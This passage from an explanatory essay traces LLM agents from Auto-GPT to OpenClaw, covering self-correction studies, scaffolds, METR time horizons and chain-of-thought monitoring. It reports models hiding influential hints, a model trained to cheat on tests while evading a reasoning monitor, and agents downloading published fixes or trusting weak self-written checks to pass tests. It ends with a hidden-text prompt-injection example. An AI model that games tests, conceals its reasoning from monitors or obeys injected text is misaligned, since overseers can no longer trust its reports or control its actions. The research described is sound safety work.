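    store lesson, and keep only the latest few
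```

One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent found both on the same desk, took the mug, and then looked for a lamp elsewhere. In the lesson it wrote afterwards, it noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. An agent that could also start over but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the result. The game signaled when the agent had succeeded, and ordinary code ended an attempt if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions.

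The method failed on WebShop. After four rounds on 100 shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement, and its lessons weren't helpful. Shinn and colleagues thought the task needed more varied searches than the agent would try.

Their most informative experiment separates the effect of the model's self-criticism from the effect of test results. GPT-4 had to solve 50 hard programming problems in Rust. In the full method, the model wrote its own tests, the scaffold ran them, and the model explained any failure before changing the program.

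| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Criticism without tests | 52% |
| Tests without criticism | 60% |
| Tests and criticism | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't determine whether a program already worked, so it made harmful changes to some that did. It didn't make good use of the error messages when it had them without the written explanation. Each difference of 8 points is only four problems, so this experiment would be weak evidence by itself.

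Bad tests can mislead the model too. On one set of Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On another, it lowered the score from 80% to 77%. On the second set, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first.

### Criticism without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. The models received no outside information between the steps. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

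Some arithmetic explains why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The score after the review is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

This is higher than *a* only if *f*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). To improve on its 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones.

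Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the scaffold used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. This makes *h* zero, so the score cannot fall, and GPT-4's rose to 97.5%. They point out that Reflexion's question-answering test used correct answers in the same way, which limits what the test shows about an agent working alone, without an answer key.

Having several copies of a model criticize one another didn't solve the problem. On the mathematics problems, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. This counts against the argument that Auto-GPT's helpers reach better decisions because their separate prompts let them disagree.

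A model can often fix a mistake that it can't find. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which models failed to locate errors that they could correct once someone pointed them out. A test result can provide some of the missing information, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a failing test may show a symptom without its cause. A critique from another model call adds no outside evidence if that call receives only the same record. The completion check in the Minecraft agent Voyager was also a model call, but it had access to the game's inventory.

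Auto-GPT's criticism field falls between these cases. The model fills it in before choosing a command, whereas the models in these experiments reviewed finished answers. The model may have a new search result or error message to respond to, or only its own last plan.

### Do newer models correct themselves?

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares published results for self-correction with and without outside help. Models that corrected themselves without help had mixed and often negative results, while stronger or external feedback improved the score in every comparison the survey lists.

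The conclusion that models can't correct themselves now looks too broad. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found improvements on many tasks. The largest came on logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, where a solution is easier to check than to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on these puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones.

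On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of all its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so the review did not improve its accuracy. In a word game with no single correct answer, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did slightly worse. Stav and colleagues had other models rate each of a set of reasoning tasks by how easy its answers were to check. Self-correction tended to help more on tasks with answers that were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

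An agent's designer would still want to know whether the extra calls would be better spent on fresh attempts. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, made this comparison with three very small programming models. The 290 test cases were ones in which a model had already failed eight times. Each method could then generate the same number of new programs:

| What the model saw before trying again | Cases solved |
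|---|---|
| Only the task | 26 |
| The task and a failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic remarks | 11 |
| The same, with facts from running the program | 26 |

Showing the models their own failed work made their results worse, and adding information from the tests only offset that loss. Larger models may use feedback much better than these did. But the result is consistent with how the 2023 agents repeated steps, since their prompts were also full of their own failed attempts.

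### Plans that anyone can read

Self-talk might be valuable even if it didn't improve results, because people can read it. In the spring of 2023, this encouraged some people who worried about AI risk. Auto-GPT kept its goals and plans in English, whereas nobody can read a goal directly from a model's billions of weights.

In an essay, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a person can learn the goal of a "language agent", such as AutoGPT or BabyAGI, by reading its files. These files list the agent's goals, beliefs and plans, and the scaffold uses them to determine what the agent does next. A weaker model could check each plan automatically and block any that looked dangerous.

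One argument that language agents are safer starts from an earlier estimate of about 10% for the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if someone builds it. That estimate is the product of four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95. According to the argument, language agents greatly reduce two of them and moderately reduce another. If the two large reductions are tenfold and the moderate one is twofold, the chance falls to about 0.05%. More modest reductions give 1.9%. These figures are offered only as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on how far one can trust the agents' written plans.

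The model might have a hidden goal of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model isn't told that its output controls an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first claim is wrong even for Auto-GPT, whose prompt lists the available commands and describes the agent's memory. The second claim is stronger, since a model keeps nothing between calls. But the same weights produce every reply, so a harmful tendency in the weights could persist without being stored in the agent's memory. Some records also contain parts that the user can't read, such as the encrypted reasoning in Codex.

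### A plan is also an input

Auto-GPT's scaffold puts the model's written plan into the next prompt, so changing the plan can change the next command. If the model instead wrote an explanation after choosing an action, and the scaffold showed it only to the user, deleting the explanation would not change what the agent did next.

In one ALFWorld game, Yao and colleagues' agent failed because of a false thought. When a person removed the false sentence and later added hints to another thought, the agent acted on the edited text and completed the task. Editing two thoughts was much easier than typing dozens of actions by hand, and it didn't require changing the model.

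An agent's written reasoning can both explain a command and serve as input for later ones. Even in Auto-GPT's earliest code, where the reasoning came after the command, it could influence the next command because it stayed in the record.

But a plan is only one of the inputs that affect what an agent does. If an agent plans to buy the kettle with the best reviews, and a web page labels one kettle "editor's choice", the label may affect which kettle it buys without appearing in the self-talk. The plan would correctly explain why the agent was shopping for kettles, but not why it bought that one. The placebo results also suggest that models sometimes make little use of the content of their written thoughts.

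### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The test used six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information that seemed to come from an unethical source. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such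 hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 answers in total. Of the hints that influenced its answers, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned 39.7%, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

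Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them. These rates are approximate because it is difficult to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had discussed an earlier experiment of this type and weren't very worried by it. They argued that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, but this was doubtful from the start, because an agent's prompt fills up with web pages, old guesses and other people's suggestions, any of which can act as a hint. They also couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4, though the later results weaken that point.

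Auto-GPT's self-talk was probably less trustworthy than that of current agents, because Auto-GPT ran on ordinary models rather than reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influences on their answers significantly more often than ordinary models do.

### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

An incomplete explanation can still help someone catch an agent misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, argues this about chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning. It proposes that automated monitors read the reasoning and flag suspicious plans, so that a person can review them or the scaffold can block the action.

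Their argument rests partly on how language models compute. To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point. Planning a complicated act of sabotage might require that many steps, while following a hint doesn't, which may be why models can follow hints without mentioning them.

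Models also tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack", or explaining that they were transferring money because a website told them to.

Korbak and colleagues warn that neither reason guarantees safety. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and a model could write harmless-looking text while the reasoning that matters stays hidden. Training could also make the text less informative, for example by rewarding short reasoning or punishing reasoning that looks bad. They recommend that developers measure how useful the reasoning is to a monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because this could pressure developers to make it look safe.

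In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and measured the effect on its written reasoning. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. On a set of hard science questions, the overall score, √(coverage × legibility), fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

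This repair rewards the model for reasoning that makes its output easier to predict. For each output, the program calculates the output's probability given the reasoning that led to it, and its average probability given other samples of reasoning for the same prompt. The reward grows as the first probability rises above the second, so vague reasoning that could have preceded any answer receives almost no reward.

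A high coverage rating means the written steps are enough to reach the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model used them. In a second, more direct test, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating before the repair. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, still less than half, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the programs that didn't cheat.

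## What made later agents of this kind work?

Better models account for most of the improvement. After 2023, AI companies trained models to call tools, reason before acting and finish long tasks, and made them able to process far more text at once. The loop around the models changed much less. The scaffold, the software that runs this loop and connects the model to its tools, can still make a large difference, often because a poor one doesn't show the model errors it could have fixed.

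### Training on tool calls

Auto-GPT described the reply format in its prompt and tried to repair replies that didn't follow it. In June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it had trained to produce tool calls from a description of the available functions, and other companies later did the same. Some APIs also enforce the format while the model writes by ruling out any next token that would break it, which makes missing braces and invented commands rare.

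Some models still make mistakes when they call tools. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several scaffolds. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often called the file-editing tool without supplying the new text. One of the scaffolds, OpenHands, ends a run when the same action keeps failing. It ended 48 of Kimi's runs for repeating this incomplete call.

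### Training on whole tasks

A correctly formatted tool call can still be a bad choice. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models to choose better actions. The model attempts tasks, and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best when the program can check the result, for example by running tests that pass only if the model has fixed a bug.

DeepSeek's method for its reasoning model R1, group relative policy optimization, shows how the reward changes the model. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, such as 1 if the result is right and 0 if it isn't. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

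*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

where sd is the standard deviation. The program then adjusts the weights so that the tokens the model wrote become more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, none of them is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be within its reach.

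When the reward depends only on the final result, an agent gets no reward if it stops too early, repeats a useless command until its steps run out, or relies on a file that doesn't exist. If it makes a mistake but fixes it and completes the task, it gets the same reward as for a flawless attempt. This kind of training therefore targets several of the 2023 failures, including the poor recovery from errors that made long tasks so hard.

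Newer agents recover from errors much better. Li and colleagues examined 192 points where an agent received a sign of failure during hard command-line tasks. In 133 cases the model diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, and this worked 116 times. It repeated itself in 11 cases, 7 of them in one run. These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ from those of 2023 in many other ways.

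The pattern of progress is consistent with a large effect, though. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The group cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way in other kinds of work.

Training can also tie a model to particular tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 percentage points when moved to another. Li and colleagues cite a study that trained the same model through different scaffolds. The model's score rose by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold built for it, but by 22.6 points in Codex. A model can evidently learn to use an unfamiliar scaffold, so a low initial score may reflect lack of practice.

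### Training to reason before acting

Auto-GPT prompted the model to write thoughts, a plan and criticism. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. This training makes reasoning that tends to end in a correct answer more likely, whereas Auto-GPT could only prompt the model for text that looked like reasoning.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, had expected agents built on language models to improve faster than they did. Around the start of 2025, Herd gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was that written step-by-step reasoning worked less well by default than Herd had assumed. People seldom write down all the steps in their reasoning, so ordinary training text contained too few examples, and models needed special training like that of o1 and R1.

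Herd's second reason was that agents were bad at reading web pages. A page's code is text, but it is often so messy that developers spent their time working around failures to extract the content. Newer agents from Anthropic and Google could look at an image of the page instead. Herd also thought companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

The first explanation has held up well. It fits the placebo experiments, in which older models often did about as well with stock phrases as with real thoughts, and later training did improve models' reasoning. But Herd's account barely covers practice at taking actions, which matters because a model can reason well about a bug and still be unable to deal with a command that hangs.

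Many of the most successful agents work on code, and a programmer's terminal already presents files, commands and error messages as text. The problem with web pages therefore mattered less than one might have expected. Much of the work companies did to improve models also made agents better, so their preference for that work now looks less like neglect of agents.

### Longer records, summaries and files

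Auto-GPT's mid-April code had a limit of 4,000 tokens, while current Claude models have context windows of a million. With a window that large, a scaffold can usually keep every command and result in the prompt, in order, so earlier searches don't drop out and get repeated.

When the window fills up, many scaffolds replace the old messages with a summary. Liu and Han tested two that do this automatically, Claude Code and OpenCode, and one that simply stops when the record no longer fits, mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent scored about as well as the others, even on tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour, so summaries probably weren't essential there. They matter more when space is short. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, a package of tools for managing the record nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens.

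Agents can also keep notes in ordinary files, such as a plan with the finished steps marked. Unlike an entry in Auto-GPT's vector store, a note in a file stays where the agent put it, and the agent can correct it when it goes out of date. A person can open the file too. For a coding agent, the program it is working on is also a kind of memory, since the agent can reread the code to see what it has already done.

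An agent that keeps notes in files can start over with an empty record, which also saves money. In the earlier example, an agent with a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per pass sent 5.15 million tokens in 100 calls. If it starts over after every ten calls, and every prompt includes 3,000 tokens of notes, the total falls to 950,000. But the agent risks losing anything it didn't write down.

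### Tests that show when the agent is wrong

The 2023 agents often had only their own judgment to rely on when deciding whether they had succeeded. A coding agent can check its work by running a program and reading any error message, or by running a project's tests and seeing which ones fail. To support this, the scaffold needs only a tool for running commands.

This requires the scaffold to report the failure to the model. Unlike the other scaffolds that Li and colleagues tested, PI sets no time limit on commands by default. In 34 runs, the agent's last command never finished, so the model never received a message that something was wrong.

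An agent can pass a test without doing the work. Liu and Han allowed web access in their early runs, and in 71% of those with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded these runs and blocked the network.

Many of the remaining failures come at the end of a run. Agents often write their own final check, and Li and colleagues found that they then treated passing it as proof that the task was complete, even when the check had missed an error. The agents of 2023 also had trouble judging when they were done, but newer ones get much further into a task before this causes a failure.

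### How much is owed to the model?

The simplest way to find out what made later agents work is to keep the scaffold and change the model. Researchers often do this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and tests determine whether its change works. SWE-bench also runs a separate comparison in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop that can run shell commands.

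The core of *mini-SWE-agent* is about 100 lines of Python, roughly as long as BabyAGI, plus about 100 more for setup. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of the problems, compared with the 70% Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished scaffold. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74%.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for several generations of Claude. Scores rose by about 24 points in each of two agents, from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, and from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4 in the older SWE-agent.

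The reverse experiment, changing the scaffold while keeping the model, gives less consistent results. Older models' scores often varied widely with the scaffold. The survey lists scores for GPT-4o from 23.2% to 38.8%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a newer model, Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a related test.

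Most such comparisons use a single run for each combination, although repeating exactly the same setup can change a score by several points. Liu and Han therefore reran many of theirs. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems three of their seven models solved, with one number for each run:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
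| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

The strongest model solves over 20 more problems than the weakest in every scaffold. Changing the scaffold changes the number solved by at most seven, and no scaffold is best for every model. Across all seven models, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the problems, the same share as running one scaffold twice.

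Scaffolds differed more in cost. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold nearly doubled its token use over 35 consecutive releases without a significant gain in score.

METR's own tests (2026) support the same conclusion. METR compared its usual scaffolds with commercial ones built for the models being tested. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and uses other model calls to rate them. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the results many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

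One possible reason is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. AutoGPT had made a similar mistake with its mathematics problems in 2023.

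The strongest evidence that the scaffold matters comes from longer or more varied tasks. Li and colleagues used 63 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with up to eight hours for each. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them in OpenHands and 19 in PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. Claude's 17-task gap is hard to attribute to chance, although it is among the most extreme in a large set of comparisons. GPT set its own time limits on most commands in PI, so PI's lack of a default limit probably hurt it less than it hurt Claude.

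Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found another large gap between scaffolds. The study tested five models on GAIA questions in three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that planned before acting, and one that divided planning, acting and rating among three roles. For Opus 4.7 on the Level 2 questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace had switched off the models' trained reasoning. Planning in the scaffold may help more when the model does little planning itself.

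In software repair, then, a few years of model improvement have raised performance far more than switching from one competent scaffold to another. On other tasks, the wrong pairing of model and scaffold can lower performance as much as using an older model would. These experiments can't separate the effects of the different kinds of training, because a new model usually combines several of them with other changes.

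### METR's time horizons

METR tracks this progress with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best agent's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

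An increase from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. That is a little slower than the reported rate, but the two horizons come from different tasks, so the figures needn't match exactly.

In January, METR (2026) replaced its task set with a larger one because few of the existing tasks were still too hard for models. The new set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. By May, METR warned in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

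The tasks in that set come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could. The horizon is measured in human working time, and an agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

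GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability, Ord's two curves would put the horizon at 80% reliability between about four and nine hours.

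Statisticians have questioned the exact numbers more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress.

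It is unclear whether the trend extends to less well-defined work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

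Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read 27 hours as a measure of office work in general. It doesn't cast doubt on the improvement on checkable tasks, where even the shorter horizons of 2025 were far beyond anything the original Auto-GPT had demonstrated.

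### What survives of the 2023 designs

Later agents use almost the same basic loop. Codex and the main agent in Claude Code both take one action after another and read the results. They also have instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, similar to BabyAGI's, but they revise it as part of their work, while BabyAGI made separate model calls to do so after every task.

A list can still mislead an agent. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggested that the model might be too quick to check off items and slow to reopen them.

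Later agents still use helper agents, but for narrower jobs. Claude Code can start one to search a large codebase or plan the next steps. A helper that reads fifty files and returns a paragraph keeps the rest of the text out of the main agent's context. This is a better reason to use a helper than there was for Auto-GPT's Idea Generator.

The plainest descendant of the 2023 agents is the "Ralph" loop, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley popularized in July 2025 and named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. It starts a coding agent with the same prompt again and again:

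```
repeat forever:
    run the coding agent on the text in PROMPT.md
```

The agent starts each run with an empty record, so its only memory of earlier runs is the plan and the code. It reads both, does one piece of work, runs the tests, and updates the plan for the next run. The loop continues until a person stops it. In 2023, such a loop would mostly have repeated the same mistakes. It became practical once an agent could usually leave the code better than it found it.

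Coding agents have mostly dropped the parts of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI that made up for weak models and small context windows. They search files directly instead of keeping their own history in a vector store, and they don't need a long response format with a required field for self-criticism. They also run programs instead of using commands such as `evaluate_code`, which had a model guess what a program would do.

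### What became of Auto-GPT

The original agent is now called AutoGPT Classic, and its developers no longer support it. In their notes on the old code, they describe it as an experiment that has finished its first research phase and recommend it only for study. They also warn that it has known security vulnerabilities and that the packages it depends on won't be updated to fix them.

The developers direct everyone else to the AutoGPT Platform, a tool for building workflows. A user connects blocks that each do one thing, such as fetching a web page or sending text to a language model, and can schedule the workflow. The user usually decides the order of the steps in advance, whereas Auto-GPT originally left this to the model.

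## How does OpenClaw, the popular agent of 2026, differ from Auto-GPT?

OpenClaw uses the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, but it runs in the background as a personal assistant instead of pursuing one goal until it stops. Its owner sends it requests through a messaging app. It keeps notes from one day to the next, and a timer can start it without a request. It can also have access to its owner's email, calendar and files, so it can do more harm if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

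Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot, a name derived from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he changed the name to Moltbot and, three days later, to OpenClaw.

OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars by March 2, 2026, just over three months after its release. Auto-GPT had about 182,000 that month, almost three years after its release. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw.

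### A request by text message

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds all the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other messaging apps. With the owner's approval, phones and other computers can also connect to it and give the agent access to a camera, a screen or a location.

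The language model usually runs elsewhere, and the owner can choose among models from several companies. The setup in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires a key for Anthropic's API, a phone with WhatsApp, and a computer that stays on, such as an old desktop.

Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking for a reminder to collect an order from Harbour Books an hour before the shop closes on Saturday. The request would go through these steps:

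1. The gateway receives the message, works out which conversation it belongs to, and puts it in a queue. OpenClaw handles one request at a time in each conversation, so two runs can't overwrite each other's records.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standard instructions, a list of skills, the memory files and the conversation so far.
3. The model returns a tool call to search for the shop's hours. The scaffold checks that the inputs have the right form, runs the search, and calls the model again with the result.
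4. The shop closes at 18:00, so the model makes a second tool call to schedule a reminder for 17:00.
5. The model writes a confirmation. The gateway sends it through WhatsApp and saves the exchange.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the scaffold doesn't run a tool call that the model writes as ordinary text, but it can prompt the model once to resend it properly. If the model fails again, the scaffold shows an error. Auto-GPT's mid-April version could instead run the previous command again.

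If a run ends without an answer, the scaffold can call the model once more to write one. When a tool has failed and no retry has succeeded, this last prompt includes an instruction to report the failure instead of claiming success.

### Memory and skills

OpenClaw stores its memory in text files. Its *Memory overview* lists `USER.md` for the owner's preferences, `MEMORY.md` for lasting facts and decisions, and a file of notes for each day. The scaffold puts the first two into the prompt at the start of a session. The model can search the daily notes by meaning or by exact words.

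When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw's scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, as Codex does. Before this, it runs an extra step, hidden from the owner, that reminds the model to save anything important. Auto-GPT's prompt also advised the model to save information, but the model had to choose when. In OpenClaw, a scheduled job called "dreaming" later scores the saved material and copies the most useful parts into `MEMORY.md`.

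The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* stresses that saving memories does not change the model's weights. The owner can therefore correct a false memory by editing a file, which is impossible with something the model learned in training. But because a memory is only text in a prompt, a note not to email the landlord before Friday makes an early email less likely but does not prevent it. For firm limits, the documentation recommends approval settings.

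A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a name, a short description and instructions for a particular job, such as making an image with a certain service. To save space, the scaffold lists only the name, description and location of each skill in the prompt, and the model can open the full instructions when it needs them. OpenClaw's *Skills* gives the length of this list in characters as

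195 + Σ (97 + *n*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + *l*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the lengths of the name, description and location of skill *i*. If these add up to 150 characters for each of 20 skills, the list has 5,135 characters, or about 1,300 tokens. Anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill, and people share them through a public registry called ClawHub.

### Acting without a request

OpenClaw's scheduled wake-up is called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation from before version 2.0, it runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. The scaffold sends the model a standard prompt with instructions to read a checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`, follow it strictly, and reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needs attention.

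Suppose the checklist has one item, to look for urgent email. At 10:00 the model reads the checklist, checks the inbox with a tool call, finds nothing urgent, and replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`. The scaffold discards this reply, so the owner never sees it. At 10:30 the model finds a new email in which Harbour Books announces that its shop will close at 15:00 on Saturday, and it writes an alert. By default, the scaffold does not send alerts anywhere, so this one reaches the owner's phone only if the owner has chosen to have them sent there.

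An ordinary timer, not the model, starts each run. But the model's next action depends on what it finds, so the owner can't predict that action.

Frequent heartbeats can be expensive. By the documentation's estimate, a heartbeat with a full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day and $8 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.2, this would cost about $38 a day before any discount for reused input. Starting each heartbeat with an empty history reduces its usage to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which would cost less than $2 a day.

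### OpenClaw and Auto-GPT compared

| Part | Auto-GPT, April 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | The user enters a role and up to five goals | A message, a timer or a signal from another program |
| What ends it | The model declares the task complete, or the user or a limit stops it | The model replies or deliberately stays silent |
| Model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | The owner's choice |
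| Actions | About twenty commands | Tools for files, programs and the browser, with skills that explain how to use them |
| Model's output | Five fields of self-talk and one command | Ordinary text or tool calls |
| Memory | A vector store, usually wiped at each start | Text files that last, with a search tool |
| Approval | Before every command, except in continuous mode | Depends on the owner's settings |

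OpenClaw can call much better models than Auto-GPT could, and most of its runs can be short. A reminder takes a few model calls, so errors have less chance to add up than in an attempt to build a business from a single prompt. But a false statement that gets into `MEMORY.md` can affect every later session, whereas in Auto-GPT it usually disappeared with the run.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize a pancake recipe on a website. The site's owner has added an instruction for AI assistants, in white letters on a white background, to end with a poem about lobsters. Visitors can't see the instruction, but the tool that fetches the page returns it with the rest of the text, so the model may add the poem to its summary.

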